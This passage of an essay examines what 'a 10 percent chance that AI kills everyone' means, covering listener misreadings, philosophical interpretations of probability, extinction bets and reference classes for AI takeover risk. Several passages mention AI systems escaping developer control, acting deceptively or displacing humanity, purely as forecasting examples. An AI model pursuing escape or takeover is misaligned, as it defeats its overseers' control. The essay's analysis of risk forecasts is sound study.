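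Some people who blamed the forecasters may also have confused the chance of winning with the share of the vote. As Big Think explained, a candidate expected to get 70 percent of the vote has about a 99 percent chance of winning. Anyone who thought FiveThirtyEight had predicted 70 percent of the *vote* for Clinton would have had good reason to call the forecast a disaster.

Behavioral Scientist's *Mad at Nate Silver About Election 2016?* suggests outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision or prediction by its outcome, as another explanation for the criticism of Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight. Yang and colleagues provide some experimental evidence for it. Their 498 participants each saw forecasts and results for ten simulated presidential elections. The researchers chose the elections so that the forecasts of electoral votes were about equally accurate whether the favourite won or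 lost. Participants still trusted a forecasting website more when the favourite had won, though the effect was small, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale for one type of chart. Marking the actual result on the chart of possible results made little difference on average.

It is reasonable to trust a forecaster somewhat less after an upset. A forecaster whose 85 percent favourites keep losing is probably overconfident, and one loss is slight evidence of that, but it is a mistake to treat it as proof.

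The wording of a forecast also affects how people judge it. *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* describes seven experiments in which people judged predictions after learning the outcome. They preferred predictions whose wording matched what had happened, even if they had seen both wordings and agreed they were logically equivalent. After a dry day, for example, "an 80 percent chance of no rain" would seem a better forecast than "a 20 percent chance of rain".

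A 10 percent chance of extinction is well below 50 percent, so someone who makes this mistake would take it as a prediction that humanity will survive. Gardner compares this with Russian roulette, in which the chance of dying is only about 17 percent but is still reason enough not to pull the trigger. He also recalls that Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury Secretary, "almost had to pound the table" to make policymakers see that an 80 percent chance of something left a 20 percent chance that it would not happen.

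The public reaction to Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" suggests that many people did not round it down to zero, although view counts don't measure what readers believed. Rounding down may be more common later. If everyone is still alive in September 2036, many people will probably say the forecast was wrong.

### Four readings of a 10 percent chance of extinction

Suppose someone says there is "a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone" by 2036. The mistakes people make about rain, drugs and elections suggest that a listener might interpret this in at least four ways. The table assumes a world population of 8 billion.

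| Reading | What the listener takes the speaker to claim | Could AI kill nobody? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Everyone dies or nobody does, and the speaker's credence that everyone dies is 0.1 | yes |
| Amount | AI kills a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people | no |
| Experts | A tenth of experts expect AI to kill everyone | yes |
| Cases | AI kills everyone in one out of ten comparable cases | yes |

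The belief reading is closest to what people who give such figures mean. "Everyone dies or nobody does" is a simplification, since the other 90 percent also includes futures in which AI kills some people but not everyone.

The belief and amount readings give the same number of expected deaths, which is the average of the possible death tolls, weighted by their probabilities:

Belief: 0.1 × 8 billion + 0.9 × 0 = 800 million

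Amount: 1 × 800 million = 800 million.

Each person's risk is also the same under both readings. If AI killed a random tenth of humanity, each person would have a 10 percent chance of dying, just as they would if there were a 10 percent chance that it killed everyone. A listener who thinks only about their own risk could therefore confuse the two readings without noticing, much as someone who misunderstands a rain forecast can still decide sensibly whether to take an umbrella.

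But the two readings describe very different worlds. For a family of four, the belief reading gives a 10 percent chance that all four die and a 90 percent chance that all four live. The amount reading, if the victims are picked at random, gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance (0.1⁴) that all four die, but a 34 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that at least one of them does.

The difference is even greater for humanity as a whole. On the amount reading, 7.2 billion people survive, about as many as were alive in the early 2010s, and they can rebuild, whereas on the belief reading there is a 10 percent chance that nobody survives. In Grey and Segerie's terms, the first is a catastrophic risk and the second an existential one. A government that expected 800 million deaths might build hospitals and stockpile food for the survivors. Neither would help after extinction, so a government worried about extinction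 would have to concentrate on prevention.

The experts reading takes the figure as the share of experts who expect extinction, which can differ from the average probability across all experts. If 10 out of 100 experts are certain of extinction and the other 90 are certain of survival, a tenth of the experts expect extinction and the average probability is also 10 percent. If all 100 experts give extinction a 10 percent chance, the average is the same but none of them expects it.

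Surveys make this confusion easy because they report both probabilities and shares of respondents as percentages. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for instance, gives the probabilities that AI researchers assigned to extinction and the percentage of researchers who put the probability at 10 percent or more. A news report might then say that 40 percent of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. A hurried reader could easily confuse the 40 percent, which is a share of researchers, with the 10 percent, which is a probability.

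Like the belief reading, the cases reading leaves open what will happen to us. But it also requires a set of comparable cases, which listeners would have to invent, as some people did for rain.

### Which readings are likely?

No published experiment appears to have asked people which of these readings they have in mind. Surveys have asked the public for their own probability of human extinction, but the answers don't show what people take such a number to mean. Evidence from other forecasts can only suggest hypotheses.

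Few people will take the probability for an amount if the forecast mentions "everyone". A forecast of rain leaves open how long the rain will last, and "a sexual problem" leaves open how often it will occur, so listeners can take the percentage as the duration or frequency. "AI kills everyone" already states the amount. A listener has to ignore the word "everyone" to conclude from a 10% probability that a tenth of humanity will die.

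The election experiments are a reason for caution. Winning an election is also all or nothing, yet people who saw a high chance of winning still expected a bigger margin. They were used to seeing vote shares as percentages. People are used to seeing death tolls that way too; histories of the Black Death, for example, often give the share of Europe's population that it killed. If the experimental findings carry over to p(doom), a small minority may think 10 percent means that 10 percent of humanity will die, and a larger group may feel that a higher percentage means a worse disaster.

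People should mistake a probability for an amount more often when the outcome is described vaguely. Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, including biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Such attacks could kill a few thousand people or several billion, so a listener could take "a 10 percent chance of doom" as a measure of the damage. Amodei's 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" is even easier to misread, because a listener could take the figure as a measure of *how* badly they will go. "Catastrophe" has the same problem. The wording in the survey of AI researchers, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", is more precise, but disempowerment still comes in degrees.

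Readers probably mistake the probability for a share of experts most often when an article cites a survey or quotes several researchers at once. This misreading should be rarer for Hubinger's figure if the people who repeat the figure keep his words "I personally think".

Researchers could test these hypotheses fairly easily. They could randomly show each respondent one of three forecasts for 2036: a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone, a 10 percent chance of AI doom, or a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. Respondents would first explain the forecast in their own words, because the rain surveys gave such different results depending on the answers on offer. They would then answer a question like this:

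*If this forecast is correct, which of these must be true?*

- *AI will kill about one person in ten.*
- *AI will kill some people, but the forecast does not say how many.*
- *About one expert in ten expects this to happen.*
- *None of these. AI might not kill anyone.*

A second experiment could look for the subtler effect seen in the election studies. Half the respondents would see a 10 percent chance and half a 40 percent chance, and all would estimate how many people would die *if the event happened*. For "AI kills everyone", the correct answer is the whole population at either probability. For "doom", a careful reader might expect fewer deaths at 40 percent, since a speaker who gives a higher probability may be counting milder disasters. If respondents who saw 40 percent expected more deaths, they would be treating the probability as a sign of how many people would die.

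If the hypotheses are right, this will happen more with "doom" than with "everyone", and more people in the first experiment will choose "one person in ten" when the forecast mentions doom. If the wording made no difference in either experiment, naming the event precisely would do little to stop people from mistaking the probability for an amount.

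## What a probability can mean when the event happens only once

Anyone who interprets "a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone" as the speaker's credence assumes that a degree of belief about a single event can be a probability. Philosophers and mathematicians have argued about this assumption for a century. Richard von Mises would have considered the sentence meaningless. Karl Popper would have interpreted it as a claim about the world, while Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti would have interpreted it as a claim about the speaker's degree of belief.

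### Von Mises and the single case

Von Mises, an Austrian-born mathematician, often used life insurance as an example. An insurer can state the probability of death for a large class, such as all insured men of 41 in one country, but not for any one of those men, because the probability rests on the fairly stable share of the class that dies each year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, von Mises held that the phrase "probability of death", when it refers to one person, "has no meaning at all for us", even if we know that person's health in detail.

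This follows from his definition. He took a probability to be the relative frequency of a result in a *collective*, an endless sequence of results that meets two conditions. The frequency must settle towards a fixed value as the sequence goes on. It must also be the same in any endless selection from the sequence, provided that the selection ignores the results themselves, as Broad (1937) explained in a critical notice of von Mises. Coin tosses that alternated perfectly between heads and tails would fail the second condition, since half of all the tosses would be heads, but every other toss, starting from the first, would always be the same. One man's death is not a sequence, so it has no frequency.

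Critics answer that this ignores the problem. We often need to judge events that happen once, and a coin that is tossed once and then melted down still seems to have had an even chance of heads. The definition also rules out more than von Mises wanted. Collectives are infinite, so strictly speaking "probability of death" has no meaning for a million people either. A follower of von Mises can reply that the infinite sequence is an idealisation, like a geometer's perfectly straight line, and that a large enough class comes close to it. That reply helps insurers, but someone forecasting extinction has no large class of cases.

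If von Mises was right, there is no such thing as a p(doom). He would have had the same objection to an estimate of 0.1 percent as to one of 50 percent, so people who dismiss the risk because it has no precedent cannot claim his support.

### Popper's propensities

Popper wanted probabilities for single events because quantum physics seems to require them. A radium atom has a probability of one half of decaying within 1,600 years, and this looks like a fact about that atom, regardless of what other atoms do. In 1957 Popper proposed that such a probability is a *propensity*, a tendency of a physical situation to produce certain results. The propensity to produce a six belongs to the whole setup for throwing the die, not to the die alone.

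In Popper's first version, a propensity of one sixth means that repeating the arrangement often enough would yield sixes in about a sixth of throws. Rosenthal objects in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* that nothing guarantees this, because a fair die could land the same way every time. We can say only that the share of sixes will *probably* be close to a sixth, which explains probability in terms of itself.

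By 1990 Popper had come to treat propensities as tendencies to produce a particular result on a particular occasion. This gives single events a probability without relying on repetition, but it also makes the claim very hard to check. The philosopher Donald Gillies calls such propensities "metaphysical rather than scientific". Other critics compare them to the explanation in Molière's play that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Ronald Giere, who defends single-case propensities, likens them to physical quantities such as electric charge. Physicists learned by experiment that charge comes in two kinds and that like charges repel, but Christopher Hitchcock points out that we have no comparable way to learn what propensities are like.

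Physicists can tolerate the problem of what a probability means for a single event, because a gram of radium contains more than a billion trillion atoms and they can count the decays. Forecasters can't count outcomes this way for the decade to 2036, because it will happen only once.

A propensity towards extinction, if there is one, could also be far from any sensible credence. Suppose the outcome depends almost entirely on whether a certain training method works on very capable systems, and researchers can't yet tell whether it does. The propensity might already be close to 0 or 1, but 10 percent could still be a reasonable credence. In the same way, 50 percent is a reasonable credence in heads for a coin that has already landed but is hidden under someone's hand. When Hubinger wrote "I personally think", he did not commit to any physical tendency of 10 percent.

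### Ramsey, de Finetti and the price of a bet

In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Ramsey described probability as a measurement of belief, considered as a basis for action. The Italian mathematician de Finetti turned this idea into a definition. A person's probability for an event is the rate p at which they would exchange a sum S, received only if the event happens, for a guaranteed sum pS.

Murphy and Winkler's choice between three dollars for sure and ten dollars if it rains is an example of de Finetti's definition, with S = 10, pS = 3 and p = 0.3. A forecaster who prefers the three dollars thinks the probability of rain is below 30 percent.

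Prices like these can be inconsistent. Suppose a forecaster would charge $3 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, and $6 for a ticket that pays $10 if it stays dry. A customer can buy both for $9 and collect $10 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. The forecaster avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $10, so the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 1. More generally, people are open to a Dutch book if and only if their credences break the laws of probability.

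Strict subjectivists require little more than this consistency and a rule for revising beliefs when new evidence comes in. The view's greatest weakness is that consistent beliefs can be absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is certain that a particular sentence rules the universe. A person can consistently hold a p(doom) of 95 percent or 0.1 percent, as long as their probabilities for doom and survival add up to 100 percent.

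Several philosophers have therefore added requirements. Ramsey himself considered a person who sees a yellow toadstool and asks how strongly to believe that it is unwholesome. He thought the best degree of belief is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This standard relies on a frequency, which exists for toadstools but not for a first extinction. Timothy Williamson argues instead that evidence supports a hypothesis to some degree regardless of what anyone believes. A detective's evidence may strongly support one suspect's guilt even if the whole town is sure that someone else did it. On that view, a person who sincerely believes 10 percent could be mistaken, because the evidence might support 1 percent or 40 percent. Williamson offers no procedure for measuring this support and thinks we should resist demands for one.

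Bets are also an imperfect guide to what people believe. A bettor may bluff, and ten dollars matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. A bet can also change the chance of the event, as when a large bet on sleeping well tonight might keep the bettor awake. The usual reply is to ask what price a person considers fair, whether or not they ever bet, and to measure the prize by how much they value it instead of in money. This resolves most of the difficulties with bets on rain, but bets on extinction have a further problem that it doesn't resolve, which is that the winner wouldn't be alive to collect.

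### How weather forecasters join belief and frequency

Gigerenzer and colleagues note that however meteorologists define the chance of rain, they check it by counting the days on which it rains. Each forecast starts as a belief about the next day and is later added to a long record of forecasts.

To check calibration, a meteorologist takes all the days with a 30 percent forecast and counts how many were wet. With 100 such days, luck alone typically moves the count four or five days from 30, so a count of 27 is no cause for concern, but 50 would show that something was wrong with the forecasts.

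Good calibration does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, one forecaster could say "30 percent" every morning and be perfectly calibrated. Another might say 10 percent on half the days and 50 percent on the other half, with rain following at exactly those rates. She is just as well calibrated, and she also helps people to choose a day for a picnic. The *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, captures the difference:

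Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast, from 0 to 1, and o is the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 30 percent forecast scores 0.09 on a dry day and 0.49 on a wet one. Over many days, the forecaster who always says 30 percent averages 0.21, and the one who varies her forecasts averages 0.17.

The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster's credence in rain is q and she announces f, the score she should expect is

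q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

Her announcement affects only the last term, which is smallest when f equals q. She therefore expects to do best by announcing exactly what she believes, and if her beliefs don't match the weather, her average will eventually show it. A listener who trusts that record can adopt her number. The philosopher Haim Gaifman calls a probability that someone is willing to adopt in this way an "expert probability".

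For extinction, both the bet and the record break down.

### A bet on extinction has to be a loan

A ticket that pays $10 if AI kills everyone is worth nothing, even to a person who is certain that it will. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The price he paid for that bet did not measure his credence in the way de Finetti intended.

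The solution is to pay the pessimist first. An optimist hands over $100 today, and the pessimist repays a larger sum R on an agreed date if the world is still there. A pessimist whose credence in extinction by that date is p expects to repay R with probability 1 − p, so the two payments match when

(1 − p) × R = 100, or R = 100 / (1 − p).

At a credence of 10 percent, $100 today is worth $111 later. At 1 percent it is worth $101, and at 50 percent it is worth $200. These sums ignore interest and the ordinary preference for having money sooner. If the lender's credence is 1 percent and the borrower's is 10 percent, any repayment between $101 and $111 looks like a good deal to both.

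The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, he paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world does not count as ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Yudkowsky would therefore owe the money even if a catastrophe killed most of humanity or AI ruled over living people.

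The formula seems to put the break-even credence at 50 percent, since 100 / (1 − 0.5) is 200. But $100 would have earned interest over those 13 years. If the interest rate after inflation is r, the repayment that matches the loan is

R = 100 × (1 + r)¹³ / (1 − p).

Setting R to 200 gives very different credences for different interest rates:

| Yearly interest after inflation | Credence at which the terms break even |
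|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

At a real interest rate of 5.5 percent, Caplan could have doubled his money without betting, and he described the deal as primarily a bet that real rates would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner commented that the deal was just a loan, apart from the publicity, and asked whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended.

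Yudkowsky's explanation for the bet makes the price even less informative. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, so he asked Caplan to bet on the world surviving in order to exploit what he called Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability". Yudkowsky stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the odds.

Even a serious bet could not isolate the risk posed by AI. Caplan said he would have accepted the same odds for the end of the world from any cause, since he could not collect after a nuclear war or an asteroid strike either. Lenders also have to consider that a borrower may forget the debt or be unable to pay it.

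A reader of Caplan's post described a different kind of bet. He had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built a superintelligence with the wrong goals and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if he thinks there is a 1 percent chance of both happening. This price comes closer to showing how dangerous Yudkowsky thought such a machine would be, but it also depends on how likely he thought it was that someone would build one.

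*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced a second bet on the terms of the first. Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Interest matters much less over under four years, so at a real rate of 2 percent the break-even credence is still about 46 percent. This bet is better evidence of a high p(doom) than Yudkowsky's price, but Colbourn may have had motives besides the odds. When he made a larger bet of this kind in 2024, he said a major motive was to show how seriously he took the danger.

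Caplan also argues that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow heavily and enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom, though that person might prefer to spend the time trying to prevent it. It is a weak challenge to Hubinger's 10 percent. A 10 percent chance of not having to repay a ten-year loan is worth only about one percentage point of interest a year, because 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.9. Few people would remortgage their house because a 5 percent loan felt like a 4 percent one.

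### What survival would show

If humanity survived to 2036, the evidence would favour a forecaster who had put the risk at 1 percent over one who had put it at 10 percent, but only by 1.1 to 1 (0.99 to 0.90). An observer who had thought the two equally likely to be right should then give the first a 52 percent chance of being right. If both repeated their forecasts every ten years and the risk in each decade was independent of the last, humanity would have to survive 32 decades before the evidence favoured the lower forecast by 20 to 1.

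Survival would count for much more against very high forecasts. If one person gives extinction by 2036 a 95 percent chance and another gives it 1 percent, survival would favour the second forecast by almost 20 to 1. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay criticising p(doom), puts Yudkowsky at roughly 95 to 100 percent. But it gives no date for that figure, so he could accept survival to 2036 and still expect extinction later.

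The Brier score works even less well, as a few possible forecasts show:

| Forecast | Score if humanity survives | Score if AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Nobody could work out a score from the last column, so any score that anyone reads will be f², which is lowest for a forecast of zero. A forecaster who cared only about her published score should therefore forecast zero, whatever she believed. A rain forecaster does best by being honest because wet days are scored as well as dry ones, but this forecast can be scored only if the event doesn't happen.

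### Does a credence need a track record?

The blogger Scott Alexander nevertheless defends numbers for events like this in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argues that people already accept calling something "very unlikely", but the phrase covers both a human landing on Pluto by 2050 and a human landing in the Andromeda galaxy, which would require new physics. Percentages give a speaker a hundred grades of likelihood instead of four or five, and listeners don't have to guess what "very" means.

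He also denies that giving a percentage implies any particular amount of knowledge. The right probability of heads is 50 percent for a coin you know is fair, and also for a coin you know is biased if you have no idea which way. People who want to know how much evidence supports a number can ask, just as they would after hearing a plain "no".

Alexander's main example is Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record. If they give a president a 17 percent chance of impeachment, that number has properties that 38 percent lacks. Events they put at 17 percent happen about 17 percent of the time, and an oil trader who relied on their numbers would make better decisions than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander sees no reason not to call 17 percent the chance of impeachment. If philosophers insist on another word, he suggests "shmrobability", as long as everyone treats it exactly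 like a probability.

The Cosmos Institute replies that Samotsvety's 17 percent is useful because the same people have given that probability to many other events. Good forecasters become calibrated on questions that resolve quickly, resemble past events and let them correct their mistakes. There is no such series of questions for extinction, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over. The essay also objects to "shmrobability". It argues that if a p(doom) is only a rough rule of thumb, people should stop multiplying it by the value of humanity's future to decide where money goes, and that if it is a serious input to policy, it should meet the same standards as other inputs.

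One can make this kind of objection without siding with von Mises. In the podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, the hosts respond to each of Alexander's five arguments and say they are not defending frequentism as a philosophy.

Alexander concedes that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about a Mars landing or tomorrow's rain, but he still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He argues that someone who knew nothing about AI should say 50 percent, and that people who find that ridiculous must know something, for instance that most technologies have not destroyed the world. The 50 percent step is weak because it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Extinction gets a half if the only other possibility is survival, but a third if the possibilities are extinction, permanent loss of control without extinction,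 and neither. A person who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer one division to the other. Alexander's case doesn't depend on this step, though, because he thinks nobody is that ignorant.

He has good grounds for saying that a percentage conveys a belief more exactly than an adverb does, but he has not shown that Samotsvety's success makes anyone's p(doom) reliable. A forecaster who believes 17 percent but announces 20 worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0009 per question, while one who announces 83 worsens it by 0.44. Over hundreds of questions, even a modest error will become detectable. Extinction is a single question, so nobody will ever find out whether 10 percent was a better estimate than 12, or even than 40.

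A credence can be informative because the speaker knows things the listener doesn't, so the Cosmos essay goes too far when it argues that a claim which can't be wrong about the world tells you nothing about it. Alexander compares a report that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent with a report that climatologists believe in global warming. From either report, a listener can learn that someone well-informed found some arguments convincing, even though the report itself isn't an argument. Hubinger works at a leading AI company, so it would be odd to learn nothing from his alarm.

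It is much harder to know whether to adopt his number the way one might adopt a weather forecaster's. In the essay's hypothetical example, cardiologists with the same training look at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure at anything from 0.1 to 99 percent. Patients would not take any one cardiologist's figure at face value, and p(doom) figures range about as widely. A listener has no record of past results to help choose among them.

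Forecasts of nearer events could provide part of such a record. The Cosmos essay recommends that researchers make claims that can fail, such as a prediction that a particular kind of training will produce deceptive behaviour. People who state a p(doom) could put probabilities on the same claims. Suppose the forecaster who says 10 percent for extinction gives a 60 percent chance that some AI system will escape its developer's control by the end of 2028, and the forecaster who says 1 percent gives a 20 percent chance. If a system escapes by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 3 to 1. If none does, the evidence favours the second by 2 to 1 (0.8 to 0.4). Either result would distinguish between them far more than a decade of survival, which would favour the second by only 1.1 to 1.

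An AI system's escape would test only part of a forecast that AI will kill everyone, because a forecaster could be right that the system would escape and wrong about what it would do next. When COVID-19 arrived, epidemiologists had models that estimated deaths from hospital admissions, and they could check those models against the deaths that followed. No tested model estimates the probability that everyone dies from the behaviour of today's AI systems, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement for that step.

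## Which class of past cases could AI extinction belong to?

Forecasters who lack a tested model often start with the frequency of similar past events. For AI extinction, they first have to decide which events are similar. People who hear a rain forecast also have to decide which class its probability refers to, and some choose meteorologists or clouds. AI experts have more sensible classes to consider, but no agreed way to choose among them.

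### One event, many frequencies

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be true, because few English people have tuberculosis. But they support opposite answers to whether John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis, should move there.

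The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later discussed this as the problem of the reference class. A single event belongs to many classes, the outcome can occur at a different rate in each, and nothing about the event determines which class is right.

Suppose a life insurer wants to know the chance that Maria, a 60-year-old teacher with heart failure, will die within ten years. These made-up records show what happened to earlier customers:

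| Class | People | Died within ten years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 60 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Teachers aged 60 | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| People aged 60 with heart failure | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Teachers aged 60 with heart failure | 4 | 1 | 25% |

All four shares are correct, and Maria belongs to all four classes. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The narrowest class here has only four teachers, which is too few, since one more death would have doubled the share to 50 percent. The next narrowest classes are teachers and heart patients, and neither contains the other. When two such classes conflict and nobody has good data on their overlap, Reichenbach thought we could draw no conclusion until we had collected more. A doctor would sensibly choose the heart patients' share, 50 percent, because heart failure affects survival far more than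 teaching does, but that choice relies on a judgement about causes that isn't in the table.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for one individual. The tools are therefore more useful to an insurer that makes thousands of predictions than to a forecaster of human extinction, who has only one case.

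### Why credences don't avoid the problem

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem arises for the rival interpretations of probability as well as for the one that defines it as relative frequency. If Maria has a propensity to die within ten years, it belongs to a situation, and someone has to say which features define that situation, such as her age, her job or the health of her heart.

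Strict subjectivists avoid the reference class problem because they accept any consistent set of credences. But their theory gives Maria's insurer no guidance about what to believe, and Hájek calls accounts like this "no-theory" theories. If subjectivists add a rule that credences should match known frequencies, they have to specify which frequencies. Ramsey's toadstool was yellow, but it might also have been small and growing under a birch, and the share of unwholesome toadstools could differ among yellow ones, small ones and ones under birches.

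The same dispute arises in medicine. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed treating medical probabilities as credences about individual patients, partly to avoid reference class problems. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that doctors would still have to decide which objective facts should constrain their credences.

Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. Maria's chance of dying is 6 percent given that she is a 60-year-old teacher and 50 percent given that she is 60 and has heart failure, and the two statements don't contradict each other. He concedes that this doesn't settle which of them she should act on. Similarly, one person could estimate the probability of extinction given that AI is a new technology, and another could estimate it given that AI is a more capable species. Both could be right, but a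 government would still have to choose which estimate to act on.

### How far apart the classes are

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), a report on the website of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, collects dozens of possible base rates for extinction by superhuman AI. The table gives his results for the first fifty years after such an AI arrives. Freitas-Groff weighted the averages because he trusted some figures more than others.

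| Class | Lowest figure | Highest figure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Species displaced by more capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. The average for known threats is so low partly because most of them are accidents of nature, which are unlikely to kill everyone. An AI that pursued a goal might be more thorough, so Freitas-Groff suspects that this class understates the danger.

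The combined estimate also depends on how the classes are averaged. If one class gives 10 percent and another 0.001 percent, their ordinary average is about 5 percent, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.1 percent. Freitas-Groff's combined estimate for extinction is about 4 percent with the ordinary average and 0.03 percent with the geometric mean. Across different ways of interpreting and combining the classes, his estimates for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

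He also estimated the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, with averages of 16 to 26 percent. On these figures, AI would be much more likely to gain a large share of the world's resources than to kill everyone.

Critics call this kind of exercise "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps putting forward its favourite class. Freitas-Groff answers that it at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. The classes are also easier to judge once their assumptions are explicit.

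### Species displaced by more capable ones

Freitas-Groff gives this class the most weight. About half of all megafauna species, large animals such as mammoths and giant sloths, died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only suitable comparison for AI, the base rate is 50 percent. But other great apes are clever too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none has wiped out another species. Averaging the 50 percent over all eight great ape species gives a base rate of 6.25 percent, and averaging it over about 450 primate species gives 0.11 percent.

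The extinction rate also depends on which species we count. Freitas-Groff projects that about 16 percent of mammal species will be extinct within a century, far below the share of megafauna that died out. Humans resemble the megafauna in size, but there are billions of us and we live almost everywhere.

Humans took thousands of years to do this damage, so the estimate also depends on how fast AI would act. Freitas-Groff gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would act no faster than a biological species, which makes the risk in the first fifty years roughly zero. He gave the other half to the assumption that AI could do in fifty years what humans did over their whole history, because it would perform as many computations in that time.

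Anyone who uses this class also assumes that intelligence is what made humans dangerous. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Humans also design AI, whereas mammoths had no influence over the design of the people who hunted them.

### New technologies

People have invented many things that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would end humanity, and none has done so. To turn this record into a probability, Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical starting point, the Jeffreys prior. It works as though we had already seen half a case of extinction and half a case of survival. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimate is

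0.5 / (1 + n).

Freitas-Groff's fifty-year results imply that he counted about nine broad categories of threatening invention, or about 81 individual inventions. The same history gives an estimate of 5 percent when counted as nine categories and 0.6 percent when counted as 81 inventions. The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Another common choice is to start with one imaginary case that caused extinction and one that did not. The estimate is then 1 / (2 + n), where n is the number of past cases, or 9 percent for nine categories.

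Since the real record contains no extinctions, the estimate depends entirely on the prior and the length of the list. The calculation also treats AI as a typical threatening invention, whereas people who worry about AI usually do so because they think it is unusual in that it could make its own plans. Freitas-Groff regards the estimate as something like an upper bound because it ignores other evidence, such as how long humanity has already survived.

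### Failed predictions of the end of the world

Sceptics sometimes class predictions of AI extinction with failed prophecies of the end of the world. The American preacher William Miller expected the Second Coming by 1844, and the broadcaster Harold Camping predicted the end of the world for 2011. If 200 such prophecies had all failed, Freitas-Groff's formula would give the next one a 0.25 percent chance of coming true.

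This assumes that a prediction's subject matters more than the reasons for it. Miller worked out his date from the Book of Daniel, so his failure is weak evidence about claims based on how engineers train AI. Warnings from specialists about their own technology are a narrower class, with a mixed record. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which it did not. Before the war, the physicist Leo Szilard correctly foresaw that a nuclear chain reaction could be used to make a bomb.

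Another weakness of the list of prophecies is that it could never show a prediction of human extinction that had come true, however good the prophets were, because nobody would be alive to read the list.

### Why the human record is always clean

A search of human history will find no case of human extinction, whether the risk has been high or low. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with one civilisation. On 500 of them the risk of extinction is 1 percent per century, and on the other 500 it is 20 percent. After ten centuries, about 452 of the lower-risk civilisations and 54 of the higher-risk ones survive. A historian on any of these 506 planets would find no extinction in the record, so they couldn't use the record to work out which risk their planet faced.

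Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. On a strict view, the historian learns nothing from the record, because she could not have observed anything else. On another view, she can regard herself as a random survivor and conclude that her planet is probably safe, since 452 of the 506 surviving planets (89 percent) are. John Leslie's example of a firing squad supports this second view. A prisoner who survives fifty marksmen could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. On either view, she cannot treat her planet's history like an insurer's records, which include the people who died. Survival to 2036 would otherwise be slight evidence against a 10 percent forecast, but on the strict view it would be no evidence at all.

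Freitas-Groff notes that the effect is stronger for old risks than for recent ones. Over 200,000 years, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 would leave only about one in 500 million species alive. We might be one of those survivors and not know how lucky we were. Over the 80 years or so since the first nuclear weapons, the same yearly risk would leave more than 99 percent alive, so surviving that period would take little luck and the effect is weaker.

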